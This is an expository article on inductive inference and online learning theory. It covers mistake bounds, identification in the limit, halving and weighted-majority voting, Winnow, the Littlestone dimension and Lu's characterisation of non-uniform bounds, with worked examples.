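# Solomonoff induction and mistake bounds: counting a learner's errors instead of identifying the target function

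## Two standards of success: few errors and finding the function

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, predicts the next symbol of a sequence from the symbols before it. Its predictions draw on every pattern that a computer program could produce, with more weight given to those that short programs produce. A mistake bound is an upper limit on the number of wrong predictions a learner makes, however long the data run. Both ideas belong to the mathematical theory of inductive inference, which studies how a learner can get from finitely many observations to a general rule.

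In the survey *Learning Recursive Functions*, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007) give the example of a physicist who measures pairs x and f(x) and tries to infer the law f that connects them. One standard of success is that the physicist writes down the correct law. A less demanding standard is that the physicist makes only a limited number of wrong predictions about new measurements. A learner can meet one of these standards while failing the other.

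### The prediction game

Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, describes learning as a series of trials. In each trial, the learner receives an input, which in Littlestone's case is a list of yes-or-no attributes, and predicts 0 or 1. It then finds out whether the prediction was right, which reveals the correct answer because there are only two possibilities. A single function, the target, determines the correct answer to every input in all trials. The learner does not know the target, but it has a hypothesis class, the set of functions it considers as possible targets. A mistake is a trial in which the learner's prediction differs from the correct answer.

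Predicting a sequence is a special case of this game. Lu (2023), in *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?*, obtains it by making the input in round t the number t. The input then gives the learner no new information, so all the evidence is in the earlier answers. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg uses this version in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), where the learner sees the bits x₁ to xₜ and has to predict the next one. Sterkenburg's predictors give a probability for each of the two possible bits. Counting mistakes requires a definite guess, so such a learner must first turn its probabilities into one, for instance by choosing the more probable bit.

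Suppose a program writes 1 in odd-numbered rounds and 0 in even-numbered rounds. The learner sees the output, 1 0 1 0 and so on, but not the program. If it guesses 0 in the first round and then always guesses the opposite of the last bit, it makes only one mistake, in round 1.

### Total and partial computable functions

The targets in this theory are mostly total computable functions. A function is total computable if some program computes it and halts on every input. The alternating sequence is total computable because a program can check whether any given round number is odd, print the right bit and stop.

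Some programs run forever on some inputs. For example, a program might take a number n, go through the squares 0, 1, 4, 9 and so on until it finds one equal to n, and then print 1. It halts on input 9 but runs forever on input 2. Such a program computes a partial computable function, which has no value at some inputs. Sterkenburg notes that the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, allows for programs that always halt and programs that don't. A person can tell that the search for 2 will never succeed once it has passed 4, but no general procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will run forever.

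This matters for prediction because a learner may run a candidate program to get its next guess. If the program does not halt, the learner never makes a guess. In *Inductive Inference of Recursive Functions*, Freivalds, Bārzdiņš and Podnieks therefore allow a predictor to make finitely many errors but require that it always produce some value.

### What finite data leave open

After eight rounds the learner has seen 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0. Plain alternation fits these data, and so does a rule that alternates but reverses the bit in every round whose number is divisible by 9. The two rules first differ in round 9, where plain alternation gives 1 and the other rule gives 0. Replacing 9 with any larger number gives another rule that fits. More data would rule out some of these alternatives, but after a million rounds every rule with a number above a million would still fit.

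Freivalds and colleagues make the same point with a black box. The box contains a program that nobody can read and outputs f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on. Suppose a learning machine must eventually stop and give one final answer about which function is in the box. It will have seen only finitely many values by then. If two functions differ only on a later value, the machine gives the same answer for both, so it is wrong about at least one.

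The rivals in the example form an enumerated class, which is a class of total computable functions that one program lists. Here the program takes an index N and a round number t, and returns the t-th bit of the rule that reverses every N-th bit. Index 0 can stand for plain alternation.

An obvious reply is that alternation is the simpler rule. Description length makes this precise. The description length of the target is the length in bits of its shortest self-delimiting program on a fixed universal machine, which can run any program. A program is self-delimiting if the machine can tell from the bits alone where the program ends. Scholarpedia's *Algorithmic probability* describes the kind of machine required, which reads only 0s and 1s, with no marker for the end of the input. The definition must fix the machine because the same function may have a shorter program in one programming language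 than in another. The idea that a very long sequence is simple if it has a very brief description goes back to Solomonoff's first report of 1960, which Gács and Vitányi quote in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926–2009* (2011).

In the example, a program for the rule with index N can consist of a fixed part, the same for every N, followed by N itself in binary. One way to mark where the numeral ends is to write each digit twice and then add the unequal pair 01. The number 9, which is 1001 in binary, then takes ten bits. A million has twenty binary digits and takes 42 bits, so a rule that agrees with plain alternation for 999,999 rounds needs at most 42 bits beyond the fixed part. A preference for short programs ranks the rival rules without refuting any of them, and the black box may well contain one of the longer ones.

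### Settling on a description

The computer scientist E. Mark Gold responded in 1967 by dropping the demand that the learner ever stop. In Gold's model, as Zeugmann and Zilles describe it, the learner sees a longer and longer initial part of the data. At each step n it puts out a hypothesis hₙ, which is the number of a program in a fixed list of programs. If the next hypothesis is a different number, a mind change has occurred. The learner identifies the target in the limit if there is a step n₀ such that

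- hₙ = hₙ₀ for every later step n, and
- program number hₙ₀ computes the target without error.

A learner identifies a whole class in the limit if it does this for every function in the class.

Suppose a learner always names the smallest index in the list of reversal rules that fits the data so far. If the target is the rule with index 9, the learner names index 0 for eight rounds, then switches to 9 when a reversed bit appears in round 9. This is its only mind change. If the target is plain alternation, the learner correctly names index 0 from the start, but no finite amount of data can prove this answer right, because the first reversal could still come in the next round. Identification in the limit requires the learner to eventually stop changing its mind, but not to recognise when it has made its last change.

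Gold's standard also requires the learner to settle on one answer. In the abstract of an earlier paper, *Limiting recursion*, Gold (1965) requires that from some point on all the guesses be "correct and the same", in case there is more than one correct answer. A sequence can have more than one correct program. For example, "write 1 in odd rounds and 0 in even rounds" and "start with 1, then always write the opposite of the last bit" are different programs for the same sequence. A learner that alternated between them forever would predict every bit correctly but fail to identify the sequence in the limit.

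### Counting mistakes

The other response to the black box is to require only a bound on the number of mistakes the learner makes. The learner never has to name a program. Littlestone defines the bound by the worst case. M_A(f) is the largest number of mistakes that a learner A makes on a target f over all possible sequences of inputs, and M_A(C) is the largest M_A(f) over the targets f in a class C. Any number at least as large as M_A(C) is a mistake bound for A on C.

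Since the definition takes the maximum over all sequences of inputs, the bound holds for any inputs in any order, even if an opponent chooses them to make the learner fail. But as Littlestone points out, the bound does not show how early the mistakes will happen. The opponent could repeat one input many times before moving on to inputs that the learner cannot yet handle. The same problem arises when predicting sequences. If the target is the rule that reverses every millionth bit, the learner from the last example predicts the first 999,999 bits correctly and makes its only mistake in round 1,000,000.

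That learner makes at most one mistake on any of the reversal rules, because the first reversed bit reveals the index. This bound is uniform, meaning that the same number holds for every rule in the infinite class.

Now consider the class of all sequences obtained from plain alternation by reversing finitely many bits. A learner that always predicts plain alternation makes exactly one mistake per reversed bit. It makes finitely many mistakes on each target, but no single number bounds its mistakes across the class. No other learner has such a bound either. For any m, an opponent can work out in advance what the learner will predict, set each of the first m bits to the opposite, and leave the remaining bits as in plain alternation. The resulting sequence is in the class, and the learner makes at least m mistakes on it. This class therefore allows only a non-uniform bound, one that may differ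 from target to target.

Lu states the difference formally. Write err(h, x) for the number of mistakes that the learner makes when the target is h and the inputs arrive in the order x. A learner has

- a uniform bound if there is a number m such that err(h, x) ≤ m for every target h and every order x;
- a non-uniform bound if there is a number m(h) for each target h such that err(h, x) ≤ m(h) for every order x.

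Neither bound depends on the order of the data. Lu also considers a weaker criterion, consistency, which requires only that err(h, x) be finite, so the number of mistakes can also depend on the order. Lu finds this less informative because nobody could state the number before seeing the data. For sequences, consistency is equivalent to having a non-uniform bound, because the inputs always come in the order 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the number of mistakes can vary only with the target.

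Non-uniform bounds also require a small change to the game. In Lu's version, the opponent must choose a target in advance and keep it, because a bound that depends on the target makes sense only if there is one. Lu compares this with the classic version, in which the opponent only has to ensure that, in every round, some member of the class agrees with all the answers so far. In the class of finitely many reversals, an opponent with that freedom could contradict the learner in every round. Some member of the class would fit the answers after any finite number of rounds, but the infinite sequence of answers might not belong to the class.

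Lu uses "inductive inference" to mean making finitely many errors, while Zeugmann and Zilles use it to mean producing hypotheses that converge to a correct program. The two tasks are related, since under certain conditions one can turn a predictor that makes few errors into a learner that identifies the function.

### History

The two standards developed over the same period. Solomonoff had attended the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's course on probability in Chicago and, according to Gács and Vitányi, wanted a completely general theory of inductive reasoning without the shortcomings of Carnap's. His main statement of the theory, *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964), treats induction as the extrapolation of a very long sequence of symbols. He wrote in the abstract that "Few rigorous results are presented." Gold's work on identification in the limit followed in 1965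 and 1967. Around 1970 Leonid Levin, a student of the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, gave Solomonoff's ideas a rigorous framework. In Riga, Barzdiņš and Freivald studied the prediction of computable functions in a four-page note, *On the prediction of general recursive functions* (1972), which Kolmogorov presented to the journal of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. In 1978 Solomonoff gave a convergence theorem for his own method. His summary of it in *Abstracts of Selected Publications* gives a bound on the expected total squared error of the predicted probabilities, which is a different quantity from the number of wrong guesses. In 1988 Littlestone applied worst-case mistake counting to functions of yes-or-no attributes, and described the model as essentially the one in Barzdiņš and Freivald's note.

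## Voting among listed hypotheses

Suppose a learner has a numbered list of hypotheses and knows that the target is one of them. The simplest way to predict is to follow the first hypothesis that agrees with every answer so far, as the learner did with the reversal rules. When a prediction is wrong, the learner moves down the list to the next hypothesis that fits.

If the target is the n-th hypothesis, counting from 1, this learner makes at most n − 1 mistakes. Each mistake rules out at least one hypothesis listed before the target, and the learner never moves past the target, because the target always fits the data.

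On some lists the learner does make n − 1 mistakes. Let hypothesis i be the sequence with a 1 in round i and 0 everywhere else, and let the target be hypothesis 1,000. In round 1 the learner follows hypothesis 1 and predicts 1, but the answer is 0. In round 2 it follows hypothesis 2 and makes the same mistake. This continues for 999 rounds. In each round the learner consults only one hypothesis, which is wrong, while all the other remaining hypotheses are correct.

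### Halving a finite list

In each round, the halving algorithm counts how many of the hypotheses consistent with the answers so far give 0 and how many give 1. It predicts the more common value, or either value in a tie. After it receives the correct answer, it removes the hypotheses that gave the wrong value.

Littlestone proves that with N hypotheses the algorithm makes at most log₂ N mistakes. Whenever it makes a mistake, at least half of the surviving hypotheses gave the wrong value, so at most half remain. The target is never removed. If the list starts with 1,024 hypotheses, ten mistakes leave only the target, and no further mistake is possible. This limit of ten holds whichever hypothesis on the list is the target. Littlestone adds that the log₂ N bound still holds if the learner updates its list only after mistakes, since the proof uses only those rounds.

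The actual number of mistakes can be much smaller than log₂ N. If the list contains the first 1,024 of the sequences with a single 1, the halving algorithm predicts 0 as long as more than two of them remain. The first 1 identifies the target, so the algorithm makes at most one mistake. The bound is exact for other lists, such as the 1,024 strings of ten bits, each followed by infinitely many zeros. As in the class of finitely many reversals, an opponent can contradict the first ten predictions and still produce a sequence on the list, so no learner can guarantee fewer than ten mistakes.

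### Weights for an infinite list

Counting votes fails on an infinite list, because infinitely many of the remaining hypotheses may predict 0 while infinitely many others predict 1. The learner instead gives each hypothesis a positive weight pₙ, with the weights summing to at most 1, and predicts the value with the greater total weight among the remaining hypotheses.

The proof hardly changes. Let W be the total weight of the survivors, which is at most 1 at the start. When the learner makes a mistake, hypotheses with at least half of W gave the wrong value, and the learner removes them. After m mistakes, W is at most 2⁻ᵐ. If the target is hypothesis n, it is still among the survivors, so pₙ ≤ W ≤ 2⁻ᵐ. Rearranging gives

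m ≤ log₂(1/pₙ).

If N hypotheses each have weight 1/N, the weighted vote is the halving algorithm, which makes at most log₂ N mistakes when one of the hypotheses is correct. On an infinite list, the weights must eventually become arbitrarily small, so the bound depends on which hypothesis is correct, and no finite bound covers them all.

Freivalds and colleagues prove the same bound for functions whose values can be any natural number. The learner predicts the value with the greatest total weight, even if that is less than half of W. Suppose survivors with total weight 0.4 give the value 7, survivors with total weight 0.35 give 8, and survivors with total weight 0.25 give 12. The learner predicts 7, and if the correct value is 8, the surviving weight drops from 1 to 0.35. A mistake always removes at least half of the weight, because the correct value had no more weight than the predicted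 one and the two together had at most W.

Let pₙ = 1/(n(n + 1)), so the weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. Each weight equals 1/n − 1/(n + 1), so the first n add up to 1 − 1/(n + 1), and the infinite list adds up to 1. If the target is hypothesis 1,000, then 1/pₙ is 1,001,000, whose binary logarithm is about 19.9. The learner therefore makes at most 19 mistakes, while a learner that follows the first surviving hypothesis can make up to 999.

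The proof assumes nothing about the target except that the learner has not yet removed it, so the bound applies to every hypothesis that still fits the data. If hypothesis 6 still fits after a million rounds, the learner has made at most five mistakes so far, since log₂ 42 is about 5.4. This is true even if hypothesis 6 fails in the next round. Freivalds and colleagues use the same reasoning to bound the early mistakes on functions outside the class, including functions that no program computes.

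### Choosing the weights

Following the first survivor is the same as taking a weighted vote with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, if ties go to the first survivor. Each weight equals the sum of all the later ones, so the first survivor always has at least half of the surviving weight. The difference between 999 mistakes and 19 therefore comes entirely from the choice of weights.

The table compares three choices. The third formula shrinks more slowly than the second for large n, and its weights add up to just under 1.

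| Position n of the target | Bound with weights 2⁻ⁿ, ties to the first survivor | Bound with weights 1/(n(n + 1)) | Bound with weights 0.7/(n(1 + log₂ n)²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 19 | 17 |
| 1,000,000 | 999,999 | 39 | 29 |

No column is best in every row. The third choice saves ten mistakes on hypothesis 1,000,000 and pays with two more on hypothesis 10.

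In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, Littlestone and Warmuth (1992) work out how far a learner can reduce its mistake allowance for some hypotheses by raising it for others, given a finite list and yes-or-no answers. Each hypothesis i is assigned a whole number Mᵢ, the most mistakes the learner may make if i is the target. If the numbers 2^(−Mᵢ) add up to less than 2, a vote that uses them as weights stays within every allowance. For four hypotheses, allowances of 2, 2, 2 and 2 give a sum of 1, and allowances of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give 1.875, so both are acceptable. Allowances of 1, 1, 1 and 1 give exactly 2, which is too much.

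For some classes this condition is also necessary. Suppose that for every way of dividing the hypotheses into two groups, there is an input on which one group gives 0 and the other gives 1. Littlestone and Warmuth show that no learner can then achieve allowances that sum to 2 or more. A weighted vote achieves any set of bounds that some learner achieves on such a class. But the assumption is strong, since a class of twenty hypotheses meets it only if there are more than a million different inputs.

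The weights can also depend on the length of each hypothesis's description. The lecture slides *Machine Learning Theory*, based on notes by the computer scientist Avrim Blum, give a hypothesis with an s-bit description the weight 2⁻ˢ. These weights add up to at most 1 if no description is the beginning of another, a condition that self-delimiting programs satisfy. If the target's description has s bits, the learner makes at most s mistakes. The slides compare this with a cruder method, in which the learner runs the halving algorithm on all hypotheses of up to b bits and doubles b when none of them fits any longer. With that method, the learner can make almost 4s mistakes.

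Weights based on the digit-doubling code from the first section give a bound of 42 mistakes for hypothesis 1,000,000, worse than the 39 and 29 in the table.

Because the bound grows only with the logarithm of the target's position, a learner can use very long lists. Hanneke and Wang (2025), in *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes*, study when the proportion of wrong predictions can tend to zero. One of their conditions concerns a list of prediction rules. The best of the first iₙ rules must have a proportion of errors that tends to zero as the number of rounds n grows, and log iₙ must grow more slowly than n. The number of rules the learner considers can therefore grow almost exponentially with the number of rounds.

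### Making the vote computable

A program cannot carry out the vote as described so far, because it would have to test infinitely many hypotheses and add up infinitely many weights in every round. Cutting the list off after the first million hypotheses does not solve this, because the target may come later in the list.

Barzdiņš and Freivald solved this problem by having the learner approximate the totals, with a precision that depends only on the number of mistakes it has already made. To find the totals to within ε, the learner goes down the list until the weights of all the remaining hypotheses add up to less than ε. With the weights 1/(n(n + 1)), those after position l add up to exactly 1/(l + 1), so the learner can calculate where to stop. It then runs the hypotheses up to that position on the rounds so far. Each run ends because every member of an enumerated class is a total function.

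An approximate total can lead the learner to predict a value with slightly less weight than the correct one, so a mistake may remove slightly less than half of the surviving weight. In Freivalds and colleagues' proof, the precision at the j-th mistake is 4⁻ʲ. Working back to the start of the data doubles this imprecision j times, so it adds at most 2⁻ʲ to the final inequality. These contributions sum to less than 1. After m mistakes, the approximate vote therefore gives 2ᵐpₙ ≤ 2, compared with 2ᵐpₙ ≤ 1 for the exact vote.

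This adds at most one mistake. With the weights 1/(n(n + 1)), the bound for hypothesis 1,000 rises from 19 to 20. Correct predictions add nothing to the imprecision.

The choice of weights also determines how many hypotheses the learner must consult. In Littlestone and Warmuth's version of the method, a learner with weights 1/(n(n + 1)) consults three hypotheses before its first mistake and 270,335 after its tenth. With weights 2⁻ⁿ, the learner needs only 19 after its tenth mistake, but the bound on mistakes grows in proportion to n.

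### The log₂ n theorem

Computable voting leads to the main theorem of Barzdiņš and Freivald. For every enumerated class there is a total computable predictor whose mistakes on the n-th function number at most

log₂ n + log₂ log₂ n + log₂ log₂ log₂ n + …

The sum can run to any fixed number of terms, and the remainder grows more slowly than the last term included. For n = 1,000,000, the first three terms are about 19.9, 4.3 and 2.1.

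The extra terms arise because the weights must have a finite sum. Weights proportional to 1/n would give log₂ n plus a constant, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The sum is still infinite if each term is also divided by log n, but it becomes finite if each term is divided by the square of log log n as well.

Littlestone and Warmuth show that this limitation is not specific to voting. A sequence of bounds Mₙ can hold for every enumerated class, up to an additive constant that depends on the class, only if the sum of 2^(−Mₙ) over n is finite. Therefore, there is an enumerated class on which every predictor makes more than log₂ n + log₂ log₂ n mistakes for infinitely many n.

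A simpler construction shows that the leading term log₂ n is unavoidable. It lists all finite strings of bits, shorter ones first, and follows each with infinitely many zeros. For any predictor and any length L, an opponent can make each of the first L bits the opposite of what the predictor guesses. The resulting string is on the list, so the predictor makes at least L mistakes on that function. The strings of length at most L occupy the first 2^(L+1) − 1 places. With L = 8, this means the first 511 functions include one on which the predictor makes at least eight mistakes. Freivalds and colleagues combine this list with a second one into a single class, and every predictor makes more than log₂ n − 3 mistakes on at least one of the first n functions in that class.

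Littlestone and Warmuth raise the lower bound to log₂ n, rounded down, by letting the opponent choose the inputs. Each input is a finite string of bits, and the i-th function returns the i-th bit, or 0 if the string is too short. The opponent can write any combination of answers into a single input, so it can always split the surviving functions as evenly as possible and then declare the learner's prediction wrong. Starting with 1,000 functions, it can leave 500, then 250, 125, 62, 31, 15, 7, 3 and finally 1, forcing nine mistakes.

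The theorem also gives useful bounds for natural classes, such as finite automata. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states. In each round it reads a letter, writes a letter and moves to a new state. The learner sees the letters but not the states. For automata with k states and an input alphabet of a letters, Freivalds and colleagues describe a form of weighted voting whose mistake bound has the leading term (a − 1)k log₂ k. They also give a lower bound with the same leading term. Trying the automata one at a time gives a bound of order kᵏ. For ten states and two input letters, the leading term is about 33, while kᵏ is ten billion.

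### A class on which halving is not optimal

The lower bounds show that voting is close to the best possible method for enumerated classes in general. For a particular class, a different rule can do better. Littlestone gives an example with nine functions on eight inputs, a₁ to a₈:

- Each of the first five functions is 1 at a single input: f₁ at a₁, f₂ at a₂, and so on up to f₅ at a₅.
- The other four functions are all 0 at a₁ to a₅ and 1 at a₆. At a₇ and a₈ they take the four possible pairs of values: 00, 01, 10 and 11.

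Suppose the first input is a₆. Five functions give 0 and four give 1, so the halving algorithm predicts 0. If the answer is 1, only the last four functions remain. They split two against two at a₇, and the two functions left after a₇ split one against one at a₈. The opponent can make the learner wrong on both inputs, for a total of three mistakes.

A better learner predicts 1 at a₆. If that is wrong, the target is one of the first five functions, and the learner can predict 0 until it sees a 1, making at most one more mistake. If the prediction is right, the four remaining functions can lead to at most two mistakes. Either way the total is at most two, and Littlestone shows that no other order of inputs forces the best learner to make more than two.

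The halving algorithm goes wrong because it compares the groups by size. The five functions outnumber the four, but they are easier to tell apart. Littlestone's optimal algorithm compares how many mistakes an opponent could still force within each group and predicts the value of the group where that number is larger. Later authors call this number the Littlestone dimension.

### Winnow: few mistakes with little computation

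A straightforward version of the halving algorithm has to go through all the surviving hypotheses in each round, as *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Monophonic Halfspaces in Graphs* (2024) points out. This is impractical for large classes. Suppose each input lists 1,000 yes-or-no attributes, and the correct answer is 1 whenever at least one of five relevant attributes is 1. The learner does not know which five, so there are about 8.25 trillion possible functions. Halving makes at most 42 mistakes, but it starts with all of these functions to evaluate.

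Littlestone's algorithm Winnow keeps just one weight for each attribute. With n attributes, every weight starts at 1. In each round, Winnow adds up the weights of the attributes that are 1 in the current input. It predicts 1 if the sum is greater than n/2, and 0 otherwise. It changes its weights only after a mistake:

- If it predicted 0 and the answer was 1, it doubles the weights of all attributes that are 1 in the input.
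- If it predicted 1 and the answer was 0, it sets those weights to zero.

If k attributes are relevant, Winnow makes at most 2k log₂ n + 2 mistakes. Each mistake is either a doubling or an elimination. An elimination never changes a relevant attribute's weight, because all relevant attributes are 0 when the answer is 0. Each doubling doubles the weight of at least one relevant attribute. Winnow doubles a weight only while it is at most n/2, so no weight exceeds n, and each relevant weight can double at most log₂ n times. There are therefore at most k log₂ n doublings.

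The total of all the weights limits the number of eliminations. The total starts at n and never becomes negative. Each doubling adds at most n/2 to it, and each elimination removes more than n/2, so there are at most two more eliminations than doublings. Adding the two counts gives the bound.

In the example with 1,000 attributes, five of them relevant, Winnow makes at most 101 mistakes. This is more than twice the bound for halving, but Winnow stores only 1,000 weights, and its work per round grows in proportion to the number of attributes. It also doesn't need to know how many attributes are relevant. Littlestone proves that with k relevant attributes out of n, an opponent can force any learner, however much it computes, to make at least k times log₂(n/k) mistakes, with the logarithm rounded down. In the example, that is 35 mistakes.

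In this version, a single wrong label can permanently set a relevant weight to zero. Blum's *On-Line Algorithms in Machine Learning* analyses a variant that halves the weights where Littlestone's version sets them to zero, and compares the sum with n. The variant makes at most 2 + 3k(1 + log₂ n) mistakes, a slightly higher bound. Blum also notes that Winnow can be adapted to infinitely many attributes, as long as only finitely many of them are 1 in each input.

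Winnow's advantage depends on the target function. A second version of the algorithm, with a suitable recoding of the inputs, can learn any function that compares a weighted sum of the attributes with a threshold. For n > 1 there are at most 2^(n²) such functions, so the halving algorithm would make at most n² mistakes on them. Winnow's bound depends on the gap between the sums for answer 0 and those for answer 1, and for some of these functions the gap is so narrow that the bound grows exponentially with n.

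## Deciding whether a finite error count is possible

Voting requires a list of hypotheses, and many natural classes are too large to list. For example, a threshold function on the real line is 0 at every point before some number c and 1 from c onward. There are more real numbers than places on an infinite list, so every list of threshold functions leaves some out. But size alone doesn't determine whether a finite error count is possible, because a learner can make only finitely many errors on some classes that are too large to list.

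For functions with values 0 and 1, Littlestone's theorem gives the exact condition for a uniform bound on the number of errors, and Lu's theorem gives the condition for a non-uniform bound. In both theorems, the learner can be any rule that turns past data into a prediction, even one that no program can carry out.

### Shattered trees

An opponent who wants to cause mistakes can plan the inputs as a tree. The first input is at the top, with one branch below it for answer 0 and one for answer 1. Each branch leads to the next input, which may depend on the answers so far. In a tree of depth d, every path from top to bottom passes through d inputs. A class of functions shatters the tree if, for each of the 2ᵈ paths, some function in the class gives all the answers along that path. The Littlestone dimension of a class is the depth of the deepest tree it shatters, or infinity if it shatters trees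 of every depth. The name seems to date from 2009, according to *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020).

The eight threshold functions with c = 1, 2, …, 8 have Littlestone dimension 3, because they shatter a tree of depth 3 but not one of depth 4. At input 4, the first four functions give 1 and the other four give 0. The second input is 2 if the first value was 1 and 6 if it was 0, and it splits the remaining four functions into two pairs. A third input separates the functions in each pair. A tree of depth 4 has sixteen paths that each need a different function, so eight functions cannot shatter it.

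Littlestone proves that the dimension is the smallest uniform bound any learner can achieve. To see why no learner can do better, suppose the class shatters a tree of depth d. The opponent presents the input at the top of the tree, declares the learner's prediction wrong and follows the branch for the other answer to the next input. After d rounds the learner has made d mistakes, and some function in the class agrees with all d answers. Because the learner is deterministic, the opponent can work out this path before the first round and fix that function as the target. As Lu points out, forbidding the opponent to change the target therefore does not lower the best uniform bound.

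The standard optimal algorithm, which did better than halving in Littlestone's example with nine functions, achieves the bound. In each round, it splits the surviving functions into those that output 0 and those that output 1 on the current input, then predicts the output of the group with the larger Littlestone dimension. An empty group has dimension −1.

Let d be the dimension of the surviving functions. The two groups cannot both have dimension d. If they did, each would shatter a tree of depth d, and joining those trees under the new input would give a tree of depth d + 1 that the survivors shatter. At least one group therefore has a dimension smaller than d, and a mistake leaves the learner with such a group, so each mistake lowers the dimension by at least 1. At dimension 0 only one function remains, because any two functions differ at some input, and that input alone makes a shattered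 tree of depth 1. The total number of mistakes is therefore at most the dimension of the original class.

Mathematicians know the exact dimension of only a few natural classes. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, compute it for intervals on the points 1 to m. An interval function is 1 on an unbroken run of points, which may be empty, and 0 elsewhere. The natural learner predicts 0 until it sees a 1, then finds each endpoint by binary search. On seven points, an opponent can force this learner to make five mistakes, although the dimension is 4: one when the first 1 appears at point 4, and two for each endpoint, which has four possible positions. Daga and Ramu find that the natural learner's worst case exceeds the best learner's by one mistake for about half of all m below 100,000, and never by more than one.

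Only threshold patterns can rule out a uniform bound. A pattern of length t consists of inputs x₁ to xₜ and functions f₁ to fₜ, where fᵢ is 0 at the inputs before xᵢ and 1 from xᵢ onward. The logician Saharon Shelah proved that a class has infinite Littlestone dimension exactly when it contains patterns of every length. *Effective Littlestone Dimension* (Delle Rose, Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2024) restates his result with later numerical bounds. A pattern of length 1,024 implies a dimension of at least 10, and a dimension of 1,024 implies a pattern of length at least 10. Shelah was working in model theory, a branch of logic in which a formula is called "stable" if its dimension is finite, as *Littlestone Dimension and Its Dual* (2026) explains.

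### A bound for each target

A class with infinite Littlestone dimension may still have a non-uniform bound. Lu proves that it has one exactly when it is a countable union of classes H₁, H₂, H₃ and so on, where each Hₙ has a finite dimension dₙ. There may be infinitely many of these classes, their dimensions may grow without limit, and each may be uncountable.

Lu's learner runs a separate copy Aₙ of the standard optimal algorithm for each part. Let eₙ be the number of errors Aₙ has made so far, whether or not the learner followed its advice. In each round the learner

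1. finds the n for which eₙ + n is smallest,
2. predicts what Aₙ predicts, and
3. after seeing the answer, adds 1 to the error count of every copy that was wrong.

The added n lets the learner choose among infinitely many copies. At the start of round t, A₁ has made at most t − 1 errors, so its score is at most t, and no copy numbered above t can have a lower score.

Suppose the target lies in Hₖ, and let S = dₖ + k. Since Aₖ makes at most dₖ errors, its score never exceeds S. The learner follows the copy with the lowest score, so that score is also at most S, and the learner never follows a copy numbered above S. Whenever the learner makes a mistake, the copy it is following also makes an error, which raises that copy's score. Each of the S copies can cause at most S mistakes before its score is too high for the learner to follow it, so the learner makes at most (dₖ + k)² mistakes in total.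 Copy Aₙ can in fact cause at most S − n + 1 mistakes, and summing these over the S copies lowers the bound to S(S + 1)/2, about half as many.

Conversely, suppose some learner has a finite mistake bound for each target. Let Hₙ be the set of targets on which the learner's greatest possible number of mistakes is exactly n. The learner has the uniform bound n on Hₙ, so by Littlestone's theorem Hₙ has Littlestone dimension at most n. Every target belongs to some Hₙ, so the whole class is a countable union of classes with finite Littlestone dimension.

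For large k, a weighted vote among the copies has a much lower mistake bound than Lu's rule. *Closure Properties for Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) uses such a vote for a union of k classes, each of dimension at most d. Each error halves a copy's weight instead of eliminating the copy, because even the right copy may err up to d times. The vote makes at most 3d + 3 log₂ k mistakes. For 1,000 classes of dimension 5, this is 44. Lu's formula gives 1,010,025 for a target in the thousandth class, which is enough for Lu's theorem because it only requires a finite number.

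### Three classes

Let H be the class of functions on the real line that are 1 at finitely many points and 0 everywhere else. H is uncountable, because each real number gives a function that is 1 only there. Let Hₙ be the functions in H with at most n ones. Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025) note in *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* that Hₙ has dimension n. The dimension is at least n because an opponent can present n different points and label them in any way, and some function in Hₙ will match the labels. It is at most n because a deeper tree would have a path with n + 1 ones, which no function in Hₙ has.

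The class is the union of H₁, H₂ and so on, so it has a non-uniform bound. If the target is 1 at five points, then k = 5 and dₖ = 5, so Lu's bound is (5 + 5)² = 100 mistakes. The closer count gives 55. A direct method makes at most 5. The learner predicts 1 at every point where it has already seen a 1 and 0 everywhere else, so it makes a mistake only when one of the five points appears for the first time.

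**Thresholds at rational points.** Let the inputs be the real numbers from 0 to 1, and let c be any fraction in that range. This class has infinite dimension because, for any d, an opponent can pick 2ᵈ fractions and split them in half with each input. It has a non-uniform bound because the fractions can be listed, and each one gives a single function, which is a class of dimension 0.

The list can order the fractions by denominator: 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4 and so on. The fractions with denominators up to 100 take up the first 3,045 places. If c is one of them, a weighted vote that gives the nth fraction weight 1/(n(n + 1)) makes at most 23 mistakes.

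**Thresholds at real points.** If c can be any real number from 0 to 1, there is no non-uniform bound, because such a bound requires the class to be a countable union of parts with finite dimension. There are uncountably many thresholds, so however the class is divided into countably many parts, some part contains infinitely many of them. That part has infinite dimension, because for any d the opponent can choose 2ᵈ of its thresholds and keep splitting them in half, which shatters a tree of depth d.

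An opponent can even make the learner wrong in every round. The following strategy is based on one of Lu's examples. The opponent keeps an interval of possible values for c, starting with 0 to 1. It presents the midpoint, 1/2, and gives the answer that the learner did not predict. If that answer is 1, then c is at most 1/2, and the opponent keeps the middle half of what remains, from 1/8 to 3/8. If the answer is 0, it keeps 5/8 to 7/8. It then repeats the process with the new interval. Exactly one real number lies in all the intervals, and the threshold at that number agrees with every answer. Keeping only the middle half ensures that this number is never one of the earlier inputs.

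Since the learner is deterministic, the opponent can work out in advance which number the intervals converge to and choose it as the target. This can fail if thresholds must be rational, because the intervals may converge to an irrational number, and then no rational threshold agrees with the whole infinite sequence of answers.

### When the count may depend on the order of the data

Consistency lets the error count depend on the data order as well as the target. Lu's 2023 paper gives only a necessary condition for it. *An Order-Theoretic Characterization of Consistent Inductive Inference* (Lu, 2026) gives a necessary and sufficient condition, and OpenAI's GPT models did much to develop the proof.

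If the possible inputs can be listed, as whole numbers and finite bit strings can, a class is consistent exactly when it is countable. Every countable class has a non-uniform bound, so the two criteria are equivalent for such inputs.

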